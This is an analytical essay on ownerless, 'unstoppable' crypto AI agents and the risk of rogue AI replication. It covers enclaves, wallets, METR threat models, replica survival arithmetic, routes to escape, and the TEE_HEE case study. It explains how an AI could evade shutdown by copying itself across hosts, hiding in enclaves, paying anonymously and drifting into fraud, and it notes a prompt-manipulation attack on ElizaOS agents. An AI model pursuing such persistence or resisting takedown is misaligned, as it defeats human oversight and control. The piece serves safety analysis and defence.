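# Unstoppable AI agents as infrastructure for rogue autonomous replication

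## What an ownerless AI agent is made of

An ownerless AI agent is a program that is driven by an AI model, holds its own passwords and money, and has no built-in control that would let a person instruct or stop it. Cryptocurrency developers have been building approximations of such agents since 2024, usually calling them "unstoppable", "sovereign" or "self-sovereign". Their usual motive is that an agent that trades or looks after other people's money is hard to rely on while its developer can access the wallet. Oasis' *The Future of Crypto x AI*, a blog post from a vendor of the necessary infrastructure, argues for this reason that agents should control their money in a way outsiders can check, and suggests making them earn enough to cover the cost of their own model use.

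If a program holds its own money and nobody, including its developer, has its password, who can turn it off? And could a dangerous AI use the same arrangement, whether its goals differ from what its makers intended or a criminal has released it? Safety researchers worry about rogue replication, in which an AI running outside anyone's control obtains computers and money, copies itself and resists shutdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic blockchain consortium, describes two ways an unstoppable agent could arise. Somebody may deploy one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary services may escape its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and copy itself.

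### The parts

The core of an ownerless AI agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a description of the task and a list of tools (search the web, run some code, send a payment). When the model's output names a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This can go on for a long time with no person involved, and the model itself does not change. Agents built on the same model differ mostly in a few small files. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and study these agents, locates an agent's identity in its fixed instructions, its stored memories and its interactions with its surroundings.

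That model can run either on a machine the agent rents or on a company's servers. Running it on a rented machine requires an open-weight model, such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training) anyone can download and use without the developer's permission. Otherwise, the agent sends each request over the internet through the company's interface and pays per use. This is much easier, but as Hu and colleagues point out, it gives the company a kill switch, because banning the account halts the agent at once. Running the weights locally removes that switch but needs more hardware. Allen and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, which can run on 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, though smaller models need far less.

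An ownerless agent also needs a way to hold money. It has no legal identity and cannot easily open a bank account, but a crypto wallet requires only a private key, which is a long secret number. Transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a public list that many independent computers keep and check, adding new entries but never deleting old ones. These computers accept a transfer if it carries a digital signature that only the holder of the matching key can produce, whether that holder is a human or a program. Anyone who has the key controls the money, and no help desk can reset the key.

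A blockchain can also store programs, called smart contracts, which hold funds and release them under fixed rules. Every computer that validates the chain repeats every step of such a program, so no single operator can tamper with the result. This repetition also makes it prohibitively expensive to run a large language model this way. The model and its loop have to run on ordinary computers off the chain, so an ownerless agent always has a host, meaning whoever operates the physical machine it runs on.

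A host can normally read everything in its machine's memory, including private keys. Developers prevent this with an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. If the agent's program generates the key inside the enclave and contains no instruction to output it, no human sees the key. Outsiders can check this through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program in the enclave, with a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can then rebuild the program from its published source code, compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the signed one.

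Attestation proves which code is running, but not whether the code is any good or the model's output makes sense. The proof is also only as strong as the security of the chip and the premises that house it, because designers built enclaves to withstand hostile software, not someone with physical access. For a long time, enclaves were also too small for large models. Nvidia's version for its AI chips became generally available in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues report that it slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7 percent, so the model can now run inside the enclave along with the key.

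Ordinary cloud companies rent out computers, and so do decentralized compute markets, networks such as Akash or io.net where anyone can rent machines from many hosts and pay in cryptocurrency. The operators advertise low prices. Akash has reported average savings of 70 to 85 percent compared with Amazon's cloud, though systematic independent comparisons are lacking. For an ownerless agent, who is allowed to rent matters more than the price. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design work about agents that outlive their owners, describes this kind of computing as something anyone, even a smart contract, can buy without an account or the consent of any company or jurisdiction.

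The last part is a currency stable enough to budget in. Bitcoin and ether prices swing too much for paying rent, so most payments between programs use stablecoins, crypto tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. Payments through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request, are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. But stablecoins reintroduce a central party, the company that issues the coin and holds the reserves. The two best-known issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it.

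### One agent's day

An agent might translate product descriptions for online shops. Its program and key would sit in an enclave on a rented server, and its model would belong to a company and run elsewhere.

When a shop pays an ownerless AI agent 40 dollars in stablecoins, no bank has to approve the payment. The coin's issuer can still freeze the agent's balance. The online marketplace where the agent finds customers can also close the agent's account, which stops new income but doesn't affect the money it already has.

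Next the agent buys model calls to do the translations. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenRouter, a service that offers access to language models, among those that accept cryptocurrency. Both OpenRouter and the company behind the model can refuse the request. Unless the model also runs in an enclave, whoever operates it can also interfere less visibly, by reading the request and sending back a doctored answer. The agent's loop will act on that answer even if the agent's own enclave is perfectly sealed. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* states that the builders of TEE_HEE, a social-media agent of 2024, trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

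When the lease on its server is running out, the agent rents a new machine on a decentralized compute market. The new host cannot read the agent's key, but it can switch the machine off, as can the data centre that houses it or the utility that powers it. If the key exists only in the old machine's enclave, it disappears when that machine stops, and nobody can ever spend the agent's money on the blockchain. The key therefore has to be stored somewhere that outlasts any single machine. Oasis describes one solution, in which a smart contract stores the key as a secret and passes it to the enclave. Anyone who can change the rules of that store would then have some power over the agent.

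In the evening the agent signs a transaction that converts its surplus into ether. It signs inside the enclave, where nobody can veto the transaction, and nobody can reverse the transfer once the network has recorded it. The only limits are those someone set beforehand, such as a daily spending cap in the smart contract that holds the funds. Outsiders can still influence what the agent signs. Allen and colleagues cite work by Patlan and colleagues, who attacked ElizaOS, a popular framework for crypto agents. Patlan's team manipulated the text the model works from and, without stealing a key, triggered transfers that served the attacker.

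Then there are the accounts. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

R is revenue. The costs are model calls, other paid tools, computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. Say the translator spent 18 dollars on model calls, 3 on tools, 12 on the server, 1 on fees and 4 on botched jobs. It cleared 2 dollars, and one more bad job would have meant a loss. Such thin margins are an obstacle, and Qu and colleagues accepted in April 2026 that the difficulty of earning enough helped explain why no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), another speculative design paper, notes that an agent that runs out of money is only bankrupt, and that anyone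 with a little money to spare can reverse the bankruptcy. This is true as long as the program, the memory and the key still exist somewhere.

### Three things "unstoppable" can mean

People who call an agent unstoppable may mean that nobody can read or change it, that nobody can take its money, or that nobody can stop it from running. Much of the confusion around these projects arises when someone proves one of these properties but claims another.

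The enclave protects the agent from being read or tampered with. It shuts out thieves and meddling developers, but also a developer who wants to fix a fault. The private key and the blockchain protect the agent's money, with two exceptions: the larger is stablecoins, and the smaller is an agent that somebody persuades to pay.

Neither the enclave nor the wallet keeps the program running. According to Nous Research, an administrator could stop the virtual machine TEE_HEE ran on but could not otherwise inspect or influence it. The builders added that they could shut down the single machine hosting it. Hu and colleagues define an autonomous agent as one that acts toward goals without continuous oversight, even though a higher power may still step in, and a sovereign agent as one whose decisions no higher power can override. By those definitions, an agent on one machine is at most autonomous,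 however good its enclave is.

The confusion comes from two uses of the word "autonomous." Blockchain developers have long applied it to smart contracts, meaning that nobody can censor them or shut them down. AI researchers apply it to systems that act on their own perception and learning. Allen and colleagues call these "execution autonomy" and "intelligence autonomy" and argue that giving an agent a wallet provides neither. The wallet automates payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each transaction, but whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut it down. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* blurs this distinction when it claims that an agent persists for as long as anyone keeps the chain running. The chain preserves the agent's balance and transaction history, but the agent also needs at least one host willing to run it.

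*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* equates "unstoppable" with the freedom to buy computing power without permission. An agent with that freedom can replace a lost server, but only if some part of it is still running to place the order. Qu and colleagues likewise point out that if an agent pays its own expenses but runs on a single host, shutting down that host disables it, however much money it has. To survive, it would need copies on other hosts, or at least the ability to restart elsewhere before its last copy stops.

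Continued execution looks like the property that matters most for the danger of rogue replication. A misaligned AI spread over many unprotected machines would be harder to stop than a well-funded one sealed in a single enclave. The other two properties also contribute, because money buys replacement servers and an enclave hides what it is running, so a host willing to shut the agent down may not know there is a reason to. Allen and colleagues leave open the research question of how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such agents on infrastructure where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene.

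### The projects, 2024 to 2026

Developers have combined these parts in quite different ways:

- **June 2024:** Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a Twitter account and a crypto wallet, which Hu and colleagues treat as the start of the trend.
- **October 2024:** TEE_HEE, an agent whose social-media password and wallet key its builders locked in an enclave; Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to the 29th.
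- **2024:** Spore.fun, an environment in which, as Qu and colleagues describe it, agents evolve, reproduce and compete.
- **February 2026:** Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen presented that month, as TBPN Digest (2026) reported; the project page, Conway Research's *automaton*, describes a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay.
- **2026:** MoltBunker, a hosting project for agents that buy servers and copies of themselves.

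## What a self-sustaining rogue AI would need

The builders of these projects want an agent that keeps working after its developer has walked away, whereas safety researchers began by worrying about an AI that keeps working when everybody wants it gone. In July 2023 METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that METR asked whether an agent could get resources, copy itself and adapt to problems it had not met before. METR did not require the model to be able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control. Anthropic's variant put more emphasis on attack skills, such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people.

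By November 2025, METR was using the name "rogue replication" with a slightly different test, which was whether AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and keep others from shutting those resources down. Despite the name, this definition doesn't include copying. An AI would need a supply of computers that nobody can take away, and running many copies in many places is the obvious way to get one.

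### From one copy to a population

To sustain itself, a capable model would first have to be somewhere its developer can't reach, which is not hard to do. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett adds that once governments know a dangerous model exists, they may be unable to prove to each other that every copy is gone, even if that is true.

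The stray copy then needs computers, and either money to rent them or a way to use them without paying. If it obtains more than it needs, it can start further copies, each of which can do the same, so the population grows exponentially. Meanwhile, hosting companies, police and AI companies try to shut the copies down.

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors have a fair chance of noticing a huge training run. A model that needs only a few chips could be in far more places, and Barnett expects that containing one would mean monitoring even small clusters. He is writing about governments that want to enforce a ban, but a host looking for a rogue customer has much the same problem. A replica on a rented server looks like any other paying customer running a language model, and if it runs in an enclave, the host cannot look inside to check.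 Barnett considers the release of an autonomous model "almost impossible" to reverse. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and his paper argues for acting early.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, claiming that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective. That seems too strong, because every shutdown still removes a copy, and the outcome depends on whether copies disappear faster than new ones start. The harm comes from how the copies earn money to cover their running costs and what they do with the surplus, since replication by itself does little harm beyond using up servers.

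### How far off METR thinks it is

METR measures a model's ability mainly by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives METR's threshold for autonomous replication as tasks that take weeks. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. It then projected the trend as aggressively as the data allowed, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, and used 20 hours as a ceiling.

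Even at that ceiling, METR expected models to fail more than half the time on software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of its examples was setting up a language model service that survives hardware failures, which is more or less the first thing a rogue AI running its own weights would have to do. METR also noted that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Models that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A rogue AI would also face opponents, such as fraud teams and police, who would punish mistakes that have few consequences on a benchmark. METR therefore called rogue replication "very unlikely" from OpenAI models that stayed on trend over the next six months.

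There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. The forecast covered only one company's models, assumed no sudden breakthrough, and extended only to spring 2026. This kind of reassurance quickly becomes outdated, because the length of task that agents can manage has been doubling roughly every four months, according to a METR figure cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

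METR has since studied whether agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. It expected robustness to "increase substantially in the coming months". An agent inside an AI company already has the weights, the chips and electricity that the company pays for. It would have to find all of these for itself outside the company, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether it could survive there.

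### Four levels of independence

METR's definition describes an outcome. Qu and colleagues try to describe the road to it. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without needing people to take part. It must work without real-time oversight, pay its own way, move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and change its behaviour when conditions change. They arrange the progress towards this in four levels:

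1. Tool-assisted agents. A sponsor supplies the accounts, the computers and the money. Anyone who kills the process or revokes the passwords ends it.
2. Economically self-sustained agents. The agent holds and spends its own money, and its expected revenue covers its costs. It still depends on one host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, and stops when that goes.
3. Replication-persistent agents. The agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys, instructions and memory to them and resume there without help. Any one machine becomes disposable.
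4. Fully self-sovereign agents. The agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the revisions and undoes the bad ones, so that it can outlast changes in platform rules and in what people will pay for.

A third-level copy consists of the agent's software, keys and memory. The model's weights need not move, since the new copy can keep buying answers from the same company as the original. A group of such agents may look widely distributed while depending on a single supplier.

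The order of the levels suits an agent that obeys the law. An AI that breaks into other people's machines doesn't pay to use them, so it could spread widely without ever covering its expenses, and would have the persistence of the third level without the income of the second.

Qu and colleagues also consider only agents that keep the top-level goal their developer gave them, such as surviving or making money, and change only how they pursue it. A fully self-sovereign agent in this sense might be completely faithful to its original instruction and still be a problem, because nobody can give it a new one.

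### Twenty-four dollars a day

The second level requires expected revenue to at least cover costs, as in the translator's accounts above. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax's estimate that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in certain configurations. At that rate, an agent that runs continuously would have to earn \$24 a day. This is a minimum, because the estimate comes from the vendor and excludes other costs.

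Qu and colleagues mention a LinkedIn post whose author said an AI agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about \$200 in a week. That is about \$29 a day, roughly \$5 above the \$24 floor. But this is one person's report of one good week, and the money came through a platform that could have closed the account.

Freelance work looks worse. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, found in 2025 that leading agents completed 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard. If a client pays \$100 for each acceptable project and nothing for the rest, each attempt earns \$2.50 on average, and the agent has to attempt a project every two and a half hours to cover the \$24 a day. A freelancer who fails 39 jobs out of 40 will also soon lose the account. Models have improved since 2025, so the 2.5 percent figure understates what today's agents can do.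 Still, the example shows that whether an agent can support itself this way depends more on its reliability than on the price of computing.

An agent that makes a profit in an average month can still run out of cash in a bad week, and its host will cut it off if it can't pay. To survive, it needs savings or a way to go dormant at low cost and restart when there is work.

### Births and deaths

For the third level, Qu and colleagues require that new copies start faster than outsiders take existing ones down:

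$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

They call this a race condition and say that the lineage persists when it holds. That is true of a large population, but a small one can die out through bad luck even when the odds favour it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each replica starts a new one at a rate of 0.10 a day, or once every ten days on average. The blogging agent could just about afford this if a new copy needs \$46 to start, a little under two days' running costs, because a surplus of \$4.57 a day would cover that in about ten days. Suppose also that outsiders take down each replica at a rate of 0.08 a day, so that the average copy lasts twelve and a half days, and that each copy replicates and is taken down independently of the others.

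Let *q* be the probability that the family descended from a single copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either a takedown, with probability 0.08/0.18, or a birth, with probability 0.10/0.18. After a takedown the family is extinct. After a birth there are two copies, and both of their families have to die out, which happens with probability *q*². Therefore

$$q = \frac{0.08}{0.18} + \frac{0.10}{0.18}\,q^2$$

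This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.8, and the smaller one applies when births outpace deaths. In general, *q* is the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate. The line of a lone replica that satisfies the condition of Qu and colleagues therefore still has an 80 percent chance of eventually dying out. If ten copies start together, the probability that all ten lines die out is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11.

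| Takedowns per replica per day (spawn rate 0.10) | Extinction, starting from one copy | Extinction, starting from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.08 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.09 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.10 or more | certain | certain |

The last row shows that defenders can eliminate the population without finding every copy at once. If they raise the takedown rate from 0.08 to 0.10, so that the average copy lasts ten days instead of twelve and a half, the population eventually dies out however many copies it started with. This may take a long time if the two rates are equal and the population is already large, so in practice defenders would want to raise the takedown rate further.

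Replicas can also be lost without a takedown. Some will go bankrupt, and others will crash or corrupt their own memory. Qu and colleagues' condition leaves out these losses, though they do refer to *viable* new copies. If one replica in fifty goes bankrupt each day, that adds 0.02 to the death rate, which makes extinction certain again in the example, even without further police action.

Demand also limits growth. At these rates the population grows by about 2 percent a day on average and doubles every 35 days. Ten copies would become about 15,000 after a year, and together they would have to earn about \$355,000 a day just to cover the floor. Demand for ten-cent blog posts is presumably too small to support that. As the copies compete for the same customers, their surplus shrinks and they spawn more slowly. A rogue population would need several sources of income, or one very large one, to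 become large, and theft and fraud are obvious candidates.

### When the copies share a weak point

All of this assumed that the replicas survive or fail independently. In practice they are likely to share the same company's model, a wallet, a stablecoin that one issuer can freeze, a hosting provider, or a bug in the code they inherited.

Suppose there is one thing that every copy needs, and on any given day there is a 1 percent chance that somebody closes it. The chance that it stays open for a whole year is 0.99^365, or less than 3 percent. When it closes, every copy stops, whether there are ten or ten thousand. More copies still protect against the loss of a machine, but the calculation that reduced the risk of extinction from 80 percent to 11 percent doesn't apply here, because it multiplies independent chances and the copies' chances of failing are no longer independent.

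The first families of self-copying agents will probably have a weak point of this kind, because their developers have a financial reason to include one. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays a kind of tax into a shared one. They expect the shared and taxed versions to come first, because those pay the developer. But a fully shared wallet also lets the developer cut off the whole family's money by withdrawing the funds. The taxed version is harder to disrupt, since each copy keeps what it needs to operate. Only entirely separate wallets leave the developer with neither control nor income.

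### Why it might never happen

Qu and colleagues take up several objections to their claim that such agents are a near-term possibility, and their answers vary in quality.

One objection is that developers have no reason to build an agent they can't control. Qu and colleagues reply that the main threat to a deployed agent is often a platform that suspends its account or changes its rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform is worth more to its owner. This gives developers a reason to spread an agent over many hosts, but not to give up control of its wallet, as Qu and colleagues' own expectation about shared wallets suggests. To explain why anyone would give up that control, they have to rely on people who release an agent as an experiment, as others released Bitcoin. Such people exist, and one is enough, but there are fewer of them than people who want to make money.

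The reply to the objection that agents cannot earn enough is that an agent could be profitable in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. The first point is right, but costs are falling for everybody. If it becomes cheap to have an AI write product descriptions, shops will pay less for them or have their own AI write them. An ownerless agent needs a margin over its competitors, many of whom have a human to rescue them when they get stuck. Qu and colleagues note elsewhere that most existing agents of this type depend on a single source of income, usually issuing memecoins.

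Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sustaining rogue AI. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across providers and jurisdictions, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is the weakest of their replies, because control by hosts and platforms sets the takedown rate. By their own inequality, the lineage goes extinct if that rate exceeds the spawn rate. They similarly argue that regulation and liability will deter law-abiding developers but not anonymous or malicious ones. This reply is more convincing, since a law against releasing an agent does not by itself take down a running copy.

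Finally, even a handful of odd programs could matter. Qu and colleagues point to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which also looked like fringe phenomena. But a population that small is also the easiest to wipe out, as the table's column for a single copy shows, so the problem would be easiest to deal with while few people take it seriously.

### What cryptocurrency adds

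Nothing in the arithmetic so far requires a blockchain, but Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a crypto wallet makes a harmful agent worse in three ways. They illustrate these with an agent whose owner tells it to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent then sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract.

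Smart contracts can give a rogue agent autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that no bank stands between the agent and its money, so there may be no practical way to halt its payments or delete its contract. A criminal scheme run through the contract can keep collecting from victims after somebody has shut the agent down. The agent has anonymity because a blockchain records addresses, not names. Investigators may be unable to work out which agent wrote the contract, or whether an agent wrote it at all. Automaticity means that a smart contract pays out as soon as its conditions are met, so strangers can do business with the agent without trusting it. For example, if the agent offers a bounty for a crime, the criminal knows that the money will arrive.

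Marino and Juels concede that exchanges that swap crypto for ordinary money often check identities, that stablecoin issuers can freeze balances, and that a public ledger helps investigators as well as thieves. They also consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by AI agents instead of people, and answer that AI agents operate at a scale humans can't and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. One could add that police can't end an AI agent's scheme by arresting it, as they usually can with a human.

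I expect anonymity and autonomy to slow down defenders against rogue replication, but automaticity most directly affects how a population of rogue AIs grows. Marino and Juels point out that the supplier in a contract may be a well-intentioned seller of computing power who doesn't know the customer is an AI.

Allen and colleagues, whose survey Juels co-edited, define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as autonomous agents that nobody can shut down, with or without crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They give two reasons to worry even about agents deployed with good intentions. First, training rewards often capture what the developer wanted only imperfectly. Second, agents with very different goals tend to find the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence.

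### Four routes to a rogue agent

The simplest route is for somebody to release an agent to do harm, which requires neither a misaligned model nor stolen weights. Self-spreading malware is already routine, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents, because every model that succeeded in its experiments is publicly available. Whoever releases the agent can also give it starting money and several copies, which gets it past the stage at which a lone replica usually dies out.

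An agent that began with an honest purpose could also drift into dishonest work. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps the same goal but adjusts its methods to whatever brings in revenue, and discovers that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. They think training the model to respect laws and ethics makes this less likely, but they do not expect the training to hold in every case over a long deployment under constant financial pressure. This route most directly concerns the projects in the previous section, whose agents already have wallets and a motive to earn money.

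A model might instead escape from its developer and move onto this infrastructure, but that is harder. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a rogue frontier system would also have to smuggle out its weights or recreate them, and the most capable models may need specialised and much larger hardware. Larger hardware costs more to rent, so the models most able to escape would also need to earn the most afterwards. Decentralized compute markets lower the barrier of passing an identity check before renting, but not the other barriers.

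A rogue AI could also stay where it is and buy whatever it lacks from this infrastructure. It might be running on hijacked servers, or inside an AI company as one of the rogue deployments that METR worries about. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* names a service, Venice.ai, that already sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Even if every project in this field failed to produce an agent that earns enough to support itself, the hosting and payment services built for those agents would still be open to other customers, including a rogue AI.

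### Five things to check

The cases that follow differ so much that a single verdict of "autonomous" or "unstoppable" would not help to compare them. Five questions do, and an agent can do well on some and badly on others:

1. Model: can anybody cut the agent off from the model that drives it?
2. Compute: can the agent obtain machines by itself, without a person's account or identity, and replace a machine it has lost?
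3. Money: does the agent earn at least what its own operation costs, from a source that would last? Gifts, a founder's deposit and a memecoin that happened to rise keep an agent going but don't make it self-funding.
4. Persistence: if someone shuts down a running copy, does another carry on, and do new copies start faster than old ones end? This includes whether the copies share a weak point.
5. Adaptation: when a platform bans the agent, a price changes or a source of income dries up, can it find another way without a human to repair it?

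## TEE_HEE, 2024: proving that no human holds the keys

On 29 October 2024, a new Twitter account named "error error ttyl" published the address of its crypto wallet. The account belonged to TEE_HEE, an AI agent built by six people from Nous Research, which develops language models, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research group Flashbots. The MEV Letter, a Flashbots newsletter, described it as a fully autonomous agent with exclusive control over its Twitter and Ethereum accounts. TEE_HEE probably did have exclusive control of the accounts for a week, but it was not fully autonomous.

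TEE_HEE did little more than post a tweet every 30 minutes. Deep Tide TechFlow, a crypto news outlet, thought the tweets read like the nonsense that other AI meme accounts were posting (*The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*, 2024). TEE_HEE was new in that strangers could check the claim that only the program itself could post from the account or spend from its wallet.

### Why a promise is not enough

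Earlier agents could not prove that no human was controlling them. Nous Research gives the example of Truth Terminal, which relied on a person to copy its tweets from the model's output and paste them into Twitter. He may have copied them faithfully, but followers had no way to know. TEE_HEE's builders call this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

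A developer can solve this only by being locked out of the agent in a way that outsiders can verify. A promise to leave the agent alone isn't enough, because anyone who has seen a password could have copied it, and nobody can prove they have forgotten it. A developer who can reach the agent's memory or instructions could also change them without the followers noticing.

### How the builders locked themselves out

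The wallet was the easy part, because the program generated the private key inside the enclave and no human had ever held it.

A Twitter account is harder, because a person has to open it and so knows the first password. The builders gave the program the login details, and the program changed the passwords to ones it had generated in the enclave. It started with the email account, since anyone who can read that email can reset the Twitter password. To prevent anyone from regaining access to the email, the builders chose a provider that doesn't restore accounts to customers who lose their password, and the program checked that nobody had set up a recovery option.

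Changing the passwords alone doesn't end all of the old owner's access. The old owner can use a phone number on file to reset a password, an app connected earlier may still have permission to post, and a browser already logged in may stay logged in. The program therefore removed the phone number, disconnected the apps and ended the other sessions. It obtained its own permission to post through Twitter's API only after these steps.

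This made the agent's control "exclusive" only in the sense that the builders had no access. Twitter can still suspend the account, delete its posts or give the account to somebody else, and the email provider presumably has similar power over the mailbox, since each company runs the servers that check the passwords. Nous Research concedes that Twitter is not well suited to such an agent, and suggests that this would change if platforms moved part of their login systems into enclaves that outsiders can check.

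The post also mentions a much simpler scheme, in which the agent signs each tweet with its wallet key and followers ignore unsigned tweets. The developer could still keep the password and delete tweets, but couldn't forge them. This would have solved the mechanical turk problem. But the builders also wanted the agent to own its account, and in their view "true property is defined by what one can independently defend".

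### What the signed statement shows

As soon as the program had changed the Twitter password, it requested a remote attestation. The attestation contains the software's fingerprint and is signed by Intel, which made the chip. It also records whether the machine's firmware is a version known to be secure, and includes a field that the program can fill in itself. The program put the name of the Twitter account in that field.

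The proof depends on the username in the statement because, in the published code, the program writes it there only after it has taken over the account. If the statement is genuine, its fingerprint matches that code, and it contains TEE_HEE's username, then the program must already have taken over TEE_HEE's account. Readers can also check the code to see whether the program ever reveals the password afterwards.

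Checking this was harder in October 2024 than the builders' slogans suggest. Phala, whose Dstack software TEE_HEE ran on, published a guide to checking the agent. An outsider had to establish that the enclave was genuine, that the virtual machine had started from a known system image, that this image had no back door, and that the machine then loaded only the published program. The signature shows only whether the enclave is genuine. Nobody could yet rebuild the system image from its source code and get an exact match, so a sceptic had to search the finished image for back doors. Phala also recommended making the agent's own program fully reproducible as a future improvement.

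The configuration file, which tells the machine what program to load, also contained passwords for outside services, so the builders couldn't publish it. Phala therefore used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving something about secret data without revealing the data. The proof showed that the hidden file matched the fingerprint in the attestation and named the right program. The file's other settings stayed hidden, so a sceptic had to trust that none of them changed what the program did. Phala expected a later release to handle secrets more simply.

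The proof didn't cover the language model, which ran outside the enclave and which the agent reached through OpenRouter. It therefore shows that the builders weren't typing the tweets, but not which model wrote them. The builders had also written the agent's program and set its schedule before they locked themselves out, so even a perfect proof could only rule out human interference after the launch.

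*VET Your Agent* (2025) tries to close gaps of this kind. It argues that agents which appear autonomous are under their host's complete control, and proposes that each output carry evidence linking it to a published definition of the agent. Producing this evidence typically takes less than three times as long as the plain call to the model. The paper lists several unsolved problems, including how to guarantee that the agent keeps running and that its output is recent. Recency is also a problem for an attestation like TEE_HEE's, which records only what was true when the hardware signed it.

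### Seven days

TEE_HEE's code was written to print the account's credentials, including the password, seven days after launch in a log that a human administrator could read. This would let the builders recover the account or pass it to another AI. The agent's exclusive control was therefore due to end on about 5 November 2024, but the attestation didn't expire then. Anyone who finds the file today can check the signature and the username, and both should still match, although the builders may have had the password since 2024. A reader would learn about the planned release only from the code or the documentation.

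The project's own documents are inconsistent about this. The code repository's description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists "irrevocable delegation", meaning a technically irreversible transfer of control, among the core requirements for true AI autonomy. But it also lists the seven-day recovery period as a security feature. By that standard TEE_HEE was not truly autonomous. Including a recovery period was sensible, because the builders were trying this for the first time and could not correct the program while it ran. The recovery feature applied to the account credentials. Nous Research doesn't mention releasing the wallet key, so the wallet may have remained inaccessible to everyone.

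The other safeguard was that the machine's owner could unplug it. Nous Research doesn't identify the owner. Phala mentions a system image copied from "our server", so it may well have supplied the hardware. Phala also claims that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent, which is more than enclaves are designed to guarantee.

It is unclear what happened to TEE_HEE after the week ended. The developers last changed the code on 7 November, according to a copy of the repository's record made that day. Later that month, a team at the ETHGlobal hackathon in Bangkok built an AI character with two personalities. *TEE.CEO*, the team's forum post, mentions that one of the personalities ran "alongside tee_hee_he". So the agent was apparently still running after the deadline, though a human may have had its password again by then. The builders don't seem to have said publicly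 whether anyone used the credentials, or when and why the agent stopped. Those details would be useful because an experiment in giving up control is most informative once people can take it back.

### Why developers want to be locked out

TEE_HEE's builders, who called their work a social experiment, wanted to show that it was possible to prove no human held an agent's keys. To find out why others build such agents, Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people who had deployed them, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most were developers, founders or managers in the crypto industry, and one was an academic. The researchers also transcribed eight recordings from Agentic Ethereum, a 2025 summit whose speakers included Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and several people from Flashbots. One researcher sorted the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed the results.

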